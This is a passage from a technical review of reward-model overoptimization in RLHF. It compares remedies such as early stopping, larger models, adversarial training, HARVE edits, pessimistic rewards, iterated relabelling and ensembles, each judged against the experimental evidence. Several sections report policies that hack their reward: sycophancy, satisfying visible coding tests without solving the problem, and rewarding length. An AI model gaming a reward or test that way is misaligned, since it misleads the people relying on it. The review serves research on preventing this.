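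But nobody can measure accuracy on every pair. Held-out accuracy is an average over the pairs in the test set, whereas best-of-1,000 picks the one answer in a thousand with the highest score. A reward model could rank 95% of ordinary pairs correctly and still give a terrible answer the highest score. The argument therefore depends on the empirical premise that whatever improves accuracy on ordinary pairs also improves the ranking of the top-scoring answers.

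### Larger reward models and more data

The main evidence for that premise comes from the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. They trained proxies of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons, kept another 10,000 for validation, and optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning, each with its own fitted values of α and β:

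| Method | Gain in gold reward | Value of d at the peak | Height of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |

The last two columns follow from setting the slope of each curve to zero. (The caption of the paper's own plot of peak scores gives α/(2β), which is where the peak lies rather than how high it is.)

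The coefficient α sets how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down afterwards. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They are less confident in the other formula close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

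They connect the two coefficients with two kinds of error. Suppose that the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

s = Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of gold reward. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is illusory, but gold reward never falls. Errors like these can explain why α is smaller than the slope of the proxy scores. They cannot explain a decline, so Gao and colleagues put β down mostly to answers unlike those in the training data, on which the patterns that the reward model learned no longer hold. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the reward model will go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

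β fell smoothly for both methods as the proxies grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from the smaller β. For example, if α/β is 2, cutting β by a fifth moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height by about a third. Using a smaller network is a standard way to underfit, and here it made overoptimization worse. However, the labels contained no noise, so the larger networks had no wrong labels to memorize.

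Gao and colleagues also found that training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons increased gold reward and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

The returns from more data diminish quickly, however. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold reward a policy can reach grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. While K is smaller than log M, further optimization raises the gold reward. After that, only more data raises it, and going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases √(log M) by just 12%. The formula fitted their results closely for every proxy size, with and without label noise.

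Gao and colleagues suspected that a reward model's robustness might depend only on its validation loss, regardless of whether it reached that loss through size or data. They plotted validation loss against gold reward at n = 1,000 and called the result "some weak evidence" for this idea. If it held in general, a developer could aim for the lowest validation loss without considering how the model reached it.

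They also ran a small test of whether small datasets failed merely because training on them ended after too few steps. They compared one pass over 2,000 comparisons, four passes over the same 2,000, and one pass over 8,000. The three extra passes left gold reward unchanged, while the extra comparisons raised it substantially. The validation losses were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655 respectively, and guessing gives 0.693, so all three reward models were only slightly better than guessing. The repeated passes slightly lowered the validation loss, so overfitting had not begun. The test shows that repeating data does not replace new data, but it is poor evidence on whether a reward model becomes more exploitable when trained for too long.

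If β comes from answers unlike the training data, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should reduce it. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold reward, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. They did not test this prediction.

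A stronger policy might find the remaining errors sooner. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger policies peaked earlier in training when the reward models were language models that write out their reasoning before they judge an answer. An 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of those tested, but did so at about step 130, compared with step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and close to the end of the run for smaller ones. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because larger policies may move further from their starting point with each step.

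### Why wrong labels do more harm than soft ones

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or a random 25% of them flipped. They repeated each run with four random seeds, then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 stored answers each. Reward hacking was more pronounced with flipped labels and with fewer comparisons.

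The result for noise supports the accuracy position. The result for data is harder to interpret, because Khalaf and colleagues count a curve as reward hacking only if gold reward rises before it falls. In some runs it fell from the start, which they suggest may happen with large datasets because the reward model's errors appear early. These runs don't count as hacking, but their outcome is worse than a rise followed by a fall. In a few other runs, gold reward fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n, which they call "reward grokking" and leave for later work. Their training made five passes over the data. Iterative Data Smoothing predicts the most damage when a network trains repeatedly on noisy labels, so overfitting may have contributed to the effect of the flipped labels.

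The harm from random flips may seem odd, since label smoothing has the same effect on average. Suppose that a labeler reverses the correct label of a pair with probability ε. The expected loss at a margin of m is

(1 − ε)·(−log σ(m)) + ε·(−log σ(−m))

which is exactly the loss under label smoothing with targets of 1 − ε and ε. For ε = 0.25 both are lowest at a margin of log 3, or 1.1.

In a real dataset, though, most pairs have only one label, which is either right or wrong. Smoothing correct labels to 0.75 pulls every pair towards a margin of 1.1 in the right direction. Flipping a quarter of the labels instead pulls three pairs in four towards an infinite margin in the right direction, and the fourth towards one in the wrong direction. These errors cancel when many pairs share a feature. Wrong labels will practically never outnumber right ones if a feature decides 1,000 pairs, but they will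 2% of the time if it decides ten pairs and 25% of the time if it decides only one.

So the flipped labels mostly corrupt what the reward model learns about rare features, which were also the weak point in the three-option example. Smoothing the labels afterwards does not fix this, because it limits the size of a wrong margin but does not reverse its sign. Asking three people about each pair and taking the majority would reduce the share of wrong labels from 25% to 16%, but would triple the labeling cost.

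### The accuracy paradox

The best-known evidence against the accuracy position comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They took reward models from many points in training and optimized policies against each, so they varied the very thing that is in dispute. The reward models judged long answers to factual questions for relevance, factuality or completeness. Separate reward models, which Chen and colleagues describe as highly accurate, graded the resulting policies:

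| Quality judged | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

Chen and colleagues used PPO to train policies from three sizes of T5, an older Google language model. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model, and the pattern was similar across sizes. They conclude that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

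That explanation is doubtful because they measured accuracy on test data, where a reward model that had merely memorized its training pairs would not have been the most accurate. The most accurate model could still have become overconfident while its rankings improved, but its accuracy would not show this.

Chance is another reason to expect the best run to use a moderately accurate reward model. If twenty checkpoints were equally good and their results differed only by chance, the most accurate one would come first one time in twenty. To show that greater accuracy makes results worse, a study would need to find a decline in quality at the top of the accuracy range that is larger than the variation between repeated runs.

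The graders are another weakness because they were hardly better than the best reward models they were helping to assess. It is unclear which way this biases the results. If a grader shares errors with the most accurate reward model, it should overrate policies that exploit those errors, which would make the paradox harder to find. The study's largest T5 model also has fewer than a billion parameters, and all the results come from one dataset with 3,853 training questions.

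Chen and colleagues interrupted training whenever the KL divergence passed a threshold, to prevent reward hacking. Their experiment therefore compares reward models under restrained optimization, where a less accurate reward model can perform better without being harder to exploit.

### Slow learning

Razin and colleagues explain how. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per answer, a training step changes the number for answer y in proportion to

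π(y)·(r(y) − average r)

where the average is over the policy's own answers and there is no KL penalty. If all the answers that the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, each of these changes is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, which equals half the average squared margin between two answers drawn from the policy. They prove that the time needed to achieve a given gain in gold reward is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is.

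They also show that a policy can learn faster from a much less accurate reward model. In their example, a reward model gives the best of N answers a very high score and ranks the others in reverse order. It gets only the pairs involving the best answer right, so its accuracy is 2/N, yet the policy quickly learns to give the best answer. The policy could take arbitrarily long to learn the same thing from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly but with tiny differences between scores.

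To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, Pythia. Some training pairs consisted of the policy's own answers. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many models. A gold reward model labeled both kinds. For comparison they added the gold reward itself and a version of it with the same ranking but compressed margins. All rewards were on the same scale:

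| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
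| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned proxies did better than the original gold reward. The increase in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers, although the accuracy figure rests on a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had built to be accurate and slow. The proxies lost their lead with longer training. Gold reward levelled off sooner when training used a proxy than when it used the gold reward directly, and in some cases it fell.

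This account fits the accuracy paradox only in part. If the most accurate reward models in that study were slow teachers, the winning ones should have given more variable rewards and moved their policies further in the same number of steps. Chen and colleagues report more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but not for factuality, and a higher KL divergence for factuality and completeness but not for relevance. Only completeness matches on both counts. (Their figures describe the rewards over the course of training, which is not quite the quantity in the theorem.)

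Slow learning can also make a reward model look robust when it isn't. Suppose a developer divides every score by ten and trains by plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty. The policy then follows the same path at a tenth of the speed. If gold reward originally peaked at step 300 and was falling by step 1,000, it will still be rising at step 1,000 in the slower run, because that policy will only have got as far as the original had by step 100. The reward model with smaller scores would therefore look harder to exploit on a graph of gold reward against training steps, even though both runs would follow the same curve when plotted against KL divergence.

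Common optimizers such as Adam cancel out a uniform change in the scale of the reward, but not a change that flattens only the scores of the answers a policy usually gives. A reward model that stopped training early may well be flat in this way, so comparing reward models after equal numbers of policy training steps will tend to make it look harder to exploit than it is. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, they found that it made gold reward stop changing sooner but did not alter the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as ending the policy's training early.

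Even in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, more accurate reward models did well when compared at equal optimization, typically reaching a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Best-of-n also avoids the slow optimization that small reward margins can cause, because it uses only the ranking of responses.

Which reward model trains a policy fastest also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models and found that none was best for every language model. The least accurate reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but without a matching increase in gold reward.

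### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

If accuracy protects against exploitation, more accurate reward models should produce better policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) tested this with ten reward models that differed only in how many of their training labels had been randomly flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, the paper compared the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and its relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

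Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75. But reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different results. These reward models differed only in random noise, so accuracy should have predicted the results unusually well.

They also worked out what accuracy would imply if every error were independent and normally distributed, as in the formula for s above. They solved the equations numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives the answer directly:

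accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to s = 0.5, so half of each gain in proxy score is real. At 65% accuracy the real share is 21%, and at 85% it is 79%. If errors behaved like this, accuracy alone would determine how exploitable a proxy is, and overoptimization would never reduce gold reward. But the actual results included clear outliers. Gold reward hardly fell under strong optimization when one of the ten was the gold model, but with another as the gold model it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some of similar accuracy.

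A good deal depends on which pairs make up the test. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, took 14 public reward models and measured how badly each one overoptimized on high-school mathematics problems, using best-of-n up to n = 1,024. They then tried 16 ways of testing accuracy and calculated how much of the variation in overoptimization each test could explain (r²). Five of them show the range:

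| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One written by a person | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

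The first row is the mathematics test in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Its correct solutions were written by humans, average 219 tokens and skip many steps, while its wrong ones were written by GPT-4 and are much longer, so a reward model can tell them apart without following the mathematics. Removing such differences and adding solutions from more models made accuracy an excellent predictor, where before it had been worthless.

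In the last two tests, a reward model gets credit only if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With one correct answer and nine wrong ones, this amounts to best-of-10 selection. So these tests predict overoptimization partly because they already involve some selection. Kim and colleagues base their measure of overoptimization on the gap between the proxy and gold curves, which depends on how the proxy is scaled. This measure explained more than 70% of the variation in the quality of policies trained by PPO, but one accuracy test best predicted the gap and a different one best predicted PPO results.

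*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) provides similar evidence from 14 reward models, including a baseline that uses only length, on five benchmarks with checkable answers. Ranking the reward models by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their results under best-of-32, with a median rank correlation of 0.86. The absolute results were less impressive. In 30 of the 70 combinations of reward model and benchmark, using the reward model was worse than always returning the answer in one fixed position, such as the seventh of the 32, when the best position is picked in hindsight.

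LMArena, which runs a site where people compare chatbots, tested reward models against human judgments for its *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. Nine reward models each picked preferred answers from the same set of 128,000. LMArena trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices, then collected 12,190 human votes in blind comparisons of the resulting policies. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that the reward models' average accuracy on questions with checkable answers correlated well with the policies' human ratings, and that accuracy on mathematics was the best single predictor. However, all the training answers came from the original Llama model, so the policies could not search for new exploits during training.

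### Which trade-off the experiments show

None of these experiments shows a less accurate reward model keeping more gold reward under equally strong optimization. Chen and colleagues come closest, but their results exclude strong optimization. The evidence that larger models and more data help is much stronger, but it doesn't quite settle the dispute over early stopping, because a reward model trained on ten times as many comparisons is more accurate for a different reason than one trained for more passes over the same comparisons. A direct test would take early and late checkpoints from a single run on noisy labels and compare gold reward at the same n or KL divergence, well past the peak.

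A reward model can rank answers perfectly, but a policy trained on it may learn slowly if the margins between the answers' rewards are small. A developer can often fix this without losing accuracy by widening the margins while keeping the ranking the same.

The trade-off most relevant to exploitation is between a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers and its accuracy on other answers. When Razin and colleagues moved all the training data from UltraFeedback answers to the policy's own, accuracy rose by 7 points on the policy's answers and fell by 13 points on UltraFeedback answers. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback answers but inaccurate on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer selecting for accuracy on UltraFeedback would have chosen the reward model trained on none of the policy's answers.

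Wen and colleagues found less benefit in testing on the policy's own answers. Accuracy on those answers predicted PPO results slightly better than accuracy on other models' answers did (a rank correlation of 0.65, against 0.53 to 0.61), but it was the worst predictor of best-of-n results. Their reward models differed only in random label noise, which should reduce accuracy on all kinds of answers similarly, so the choice of test answers would make little difference.

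Where the trade-off does occur, it can be small. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model on an equal mixture, and its accuracy was within 2 points of the best on the policy's own answers and within half a point of the best on UltraFeedback.

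## The case that robustness has to be trained for

GRM, the regularized reward model from Yang and colleagues, resisted exploitation well in their tests. Yet when a public GRM with 3 billion parameters scores a sound answer to a legal or compliance question and a copy without the necessary caveats, the sound answer gets the higher score only 21% of the time.

Loosening the fit or improving accuracy doesn't target a rare error like this. Early stopping and label smoothing work the same way wherever the errors are, and a rare error hardly affects average accuracy. Since optimization amounts to a search for such errors, some researchers conclude that developers should run the search first and correct the reward model wherever it turns out to be wrong.

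### Errors that an average hides

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, found GRM's blind spot with RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to include one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing general-purpose test. The flaws fall into 13 kinds, such as unsupported claims of authority and missing steps in an argument.

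Eight public reward models chose the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the paper's 967 test pairs, and every model scored below 70% on at least one kind of flaw. Larger models didn't always score higher. InternLM2 with 20 billion parameters reached 79.9%, behind two Skywork models with 3 and 8 billion. But these models also differ in their training data, and the large InternLM2 beat the 1.8-billion-parameter version by 10 points. So the result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxy reward models are harder to exploit when the data are the same.

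HARVE itself is a way to correct a known error without retraining. In these reward models the score is a dot product, r = w·h, where h is the list of numbers that the network computes for an answer and w is a fixed list of weights. For each kind of flaw, the method takes the training pairs that the model gets wrong and averages the difference between h for the flawed answer and h for the good one. This gives a direction in which flawed answers gain score. The weights then change to

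w_new = w − αPw

where Pw is the part of w that lies along the directions for the model's three or four worst flaws. With α = 1, moving an answer in those directions no longer affects its score. The paper chose a value between 1.1 and 2.5 for every model, which means that the edited models penalize what they used to reward.

The edit raised the share of correct choices on the targeted flaws by 21.1 points on average. Fine-tuning on the same flawed answers, mixed with ordinary comparisons, raised it by only 7.4 points. But Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train any policies against the edited models, and a policy could still exploit other directions.

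### Searching for errors before the policy does

HARVE requires someone to have already noticed the flaw. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the discovery with Adv-RM. They use reinforcement learning to train a separate language model, the adversary, to write answers that the target reward model scores well and a second reward model scores very badly. They keep an answer only if the two models' scores differ far more than they do for ordinary answers. Each answer they keep is paired with an ordinary answer and labeled the loser. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original dataset and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the adversary's search stopped succeeding.

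Because a second reward model replaces the human judge, the new labels require no human work but can be wrong. In a search against three large public reward models, human judges confirmed that the adversary's answer was worse in 79% to 100% of pairs. For policies that had trained too long against the same reward models, the figure was 18% to 24%. In a simulation, such policies often still wrote good answers with minor quirks.

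That contrast is a reason to doubt the method, since errors that an ordinary policy would never reach don't need correcting. The method should be judged by the policies trained on the corrected reward model. In a simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, these policies did at least as well as policies trained with an ensemble, whether the ensemble used the mean score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Their peak gold reward was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, and most of the benefit was that quality held up after the peak. With real preference data and AI judges, the policies improved on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, and training was more stable than with either ensemble.

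When exploitation is measured by training steps, a reward model can look harder to exploit because the policy learns from it more slowly. Bukharin and colleagues gave all their reward models' scores the same mean and spread, and the peak in the simulation was no lower, so slow learning is probably not the main explanation. A comparison at equal KL divergence would have been more convincing.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM against several other remedies, including InfoRM, the information bottleneck from Miao and colleagues. Their own method also trains an adversary, but it uses an auditor instead of a second reward model. The auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal representation of an answer and estimates the probability A that the answer's quality is genuine.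 When they later train a policy, they multiply the reward r by A^γ, where γ sets the severity of the penalty. This only works as intended for positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a fraction raises it. For comparison, they also retrained the reward model on the adversary's answers without using the auditor.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent except for helpfulness, which is a score. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means satisfying the visible tests of a coding problem without solving it:

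| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained on adversary's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
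| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

InfoRM does not target any particular exploit, yet it reduced sycophancy more than Adv-RM did and gaming by about as much. It removed 71% of the sycophancy that ordinary training had added. So the claim that untargeted changes leave most exploits in place is too strong.

InfoRM's policy lost 14 points of helpfulness compared with ordinary training, and Adv-RM's lost 6. Weaker optimization would also reduce both sycophancy and helpfulness, as the KL penalty shows. But Adv-RM beat the KL penalty on all four measures, which weaker optimization can't easily explain. The auditor did better still, although Beigi and colleagues were proposing it and ran the competing methods themselves.

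Wrong labels are less of a problem in mathematics, where a program can compare a step with a reference solution. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a reward model that judges single steps of a solution against a generator that tries to produce errors it will miss. Half of the training steps were correct, and the other half came from current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model would still detect earlier errors. When the reward model guided other language models through mathematics problems, their accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing method, and up to 5.3 points higher on unfamiliar kinds of problem. But these models drew at most five candidates per step, which puts little optimization pressure on a reward model.

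### Training on altered answers

An adversary isn't strictly necessary. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study reward models alongside models that rank search results, because failure is easy to define for both: after some alteration, a bad text outscores a good one. During training they make altered copies of each answer, with small changes to the wording or an unrelated sentence added, and charge the model a penalty of

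max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

times a weight that sets the strength of the training. The penalty is zero unless the alteration raised the score. They combine this with training under small shifts in the numbers that represent each word.

They then used ordinary and robust reward models to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, at two KL penalty settings. Policies trained against the robust models drifted less from the starting policy, and the drift was smallest at high strength. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the policies on about 1,800 prompts. With the lighter penalty, it preferred the policy from the medium-strength reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 42.6%. With the heavier penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant. The results at high strength were nearly the same as at medium, with no significant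 difference between them.

The ordinary policies don't seem to have passed their peak. With the ordinary reward model, the policy under the lighter penalty moved further and beat the untrained model more often than the policy under the heavier penalty did (55.5% against 52.5%). Drifting less therefore doesn't seem to explain the robust reward models' better results by itself, and policies trained with them seem to have given better answers for the same amount of movement. The comparison also means that the experiment stopped short of the strong optimization under which exploitation does most harm.

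The high-strength reward model had a worse validation loss than the ordinary one, but the policies optimized against it were better. This is evidence against the idea that a reward model's robustness depends only on its validation loss. Gao and colleagues had found weak support for that idea.

### Lowering whatever wins

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, go further and lower the score of whatever best-of-n selects, without checking whether it is bad. After ordinary training, they fine-tune the reward model to minimize

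(score of the best of n answers − score of a reference answer) + c·(loss on the preference data)

with n = 64. The first term pushes the selected answer's score down, and the second resists if human comparisons support the high score.

The three-option example from Zhu and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose option 3 has won its only comparison, and the reference answers contain each option a third of the time. While option 3 is on top, the first term pushes its learned reward down with a slope of 2/3. Its single comparison is one of 1,001, so if the loss is an average, that comparison pushes the reward up with a slope of at most c/1,001, or about 0.01 for c = 10, the value Xu and colleagues used. Option 3's reward therefore falls until it equals option 1's. It falls no further, because the penalty acts only on the top answer. Option 1's lead over option 2 rests on a thousand comparisons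 and shrinks only from 1.0 to 0.84. A policy that breaks the tie between options 1 and 3 at random gets an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0 under full fitting and 1 under early stopping.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of summaries that an AI judge preferred to a human-written one, with the policy's KL divergence in brackets:

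| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one did not. But the best results with each were practically equal, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without improving on it. With a penalty, the pessimistic model did worse, which suggests that it scores some good answers too low. The gain was clearer on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the true score is known. The pessimistic model without a KL penalty reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary model with one.

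In best-of-64, the pessimistic model raised the win rate on summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. But its lead narrowed from 9.8 points at n = 16 to 2.6 points at n = 128, because the ordinary model was still improving with n. If the pessimistic model were only harder to exploit, its lead should have widened as n increased.

### New labels in every round

Another way to find a reward model's errors is to let the policy exploit them and then ask people to judge the results. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the process four times. In each round, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one, and a new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters was trained on the labels. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

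In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training on the pooled labels from all rounds worked best. Pooling adds data, which is known to help, but that can't be the whole explanation, because reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also avoided the collapse with no more data than in the first round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, rather than pooling their data, added little with the smaller proxies.

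The starting point for each new policy also mattered, and going back to the original model every time was the most reliable choice. A better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had overoptimized never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

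### What it costs

An ordinary run in the experiments of Bukharin and colleagues took 224 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM requires another adversary and another reward model, which together take another 224 hours, so two rounds brought the total to 672 hours. Relabelling also needs new human judgments.

Reweighting existing comparisons is a cheaper way to keep a reward model up to date with its policy than collecting new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to the comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers, which improved both the reward model and the final policy. However, reweighting cannot supply a judgment on a kind of answer that nobody has compared.

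Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal states into the reward model and update only its last layers. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. One part of their loss widens the gaps between scores, the opposite of smoothing, and removing it lowered the policy's win rate by 2 points. But each new comparison treats the reward model's highest-scored answer as the winner and its lowest-scored answer as the loser, so if the highest-scored answer is an exploit, the update reinforces the error.

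A further worry is that a reward model trained on strange answers will get worse at judging normal ones. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* provides one of the more direct measurements. In it, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use a reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards answers that the reward model misjudges. They do this for 5% of the training pairs and add the corrected comparisons to the data. These are the accuracy figures before and after each kind of robustness training, in percent:

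| Method | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adv-RM | RewardBench | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Tamber and colleagues, medium strength | Two preference benchmarks | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Anthropic's HH dataset | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| HARVE, mean of eight models | Flaws that the edit did not target | 79.9 | 80.9 |

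Any losses are small. Pathmanathan and Huang tested on 512 pairs from each dataset, so each of their figures has a standard error of about 2 points, and even the larger drop could be due to chance.

Averages can hide losses here too. Adv-RM gained on difficult conversations and on reasoning but lost a point on ordinary chat. HARVE lowered accuracy on untargeted flaws for three of the eight models, by up to 1.9 points. On a separate benchmark, it also lowered one model's mathematics score and another model's coding score by 7 points each. Xu and colleagues, like Wolf and colleagues, judged their methods mainly by the resulting policies. The closest thing to a measured loss in their results is the drop from 40.2% to 36.0% when the pessimistic reward model was used with a KL penalty.

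### Errors that the search misses

The more serious objection is that this kind of training corrects only the errors that somebody looked for. Tamber and colleagues found that robustness to small edits carried over poorly to inserted sentences, and they stress that "no method achieves perfect robustness". Before their combined training, an automated search using simple edits could push a bad answer above a good one in 93% of cases. Afterwards it succeeded in 63%, though it needed nearly three times as many edits. When the search swapped in plausible words, its success rate fell only from 99% to 97%. Pathmanathan and Huang's reward models became more robust on average across four kinds of alteration, but slightly less robust to one of them, capitalization.

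Likewise, when Adv-RM's search fails after two rounds, there may still be exploits that this particular search can't find. Running it for longer may not help, because adding more than about 1,000 of its pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the adversary's answers.

Adv-RM also identifies a bad answer only by the second reward model's low score, so it can't find an error that both models make. Beigi and colleagues think it did relatively little against sycophancy because both reward models had learned the same bias from the same data. Fresh labels would correct such an error if it came from the reward models, but not if the labelers themselves prefer answers that agree with them.

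## Whether exploited errors are random or shared

If labelers prefer answers that agree with them, fitting the reward model less closely to the data will not remove that bias. Early stopping and label smoothing target accidental errors, which come from a few odd comparisons or from the model's random starting weights. How much they can help depends on how many of the exploited errors are accidental.

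Ensembles can be used to measure whether exploited errors are random or shared. Reward models that differ only in their random seeds make different accidental errors, but they all learn any consistent bias in the data. Averaging their scores shrinks the errors that differ but not the ones they share, so any exploitation that remains comes from shared errors.

### What averaging can remove

If the proxy score is the sum of gold reward X and an independent error Z, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of gold reward on average. This fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts X from the proxy score. The slope equals the covariance of X and the proxy score divided by the variance of the proxy score, and the covariance is Var(X) because Z is independent of X.

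Now take k reward models. Each makes its own error with variance Var(Z), and all of them make the same further error S. Averaging divides the variance of the individual errors by k and does nothing to S, so the fraction becomes

Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(S) + Var(Z)/k)

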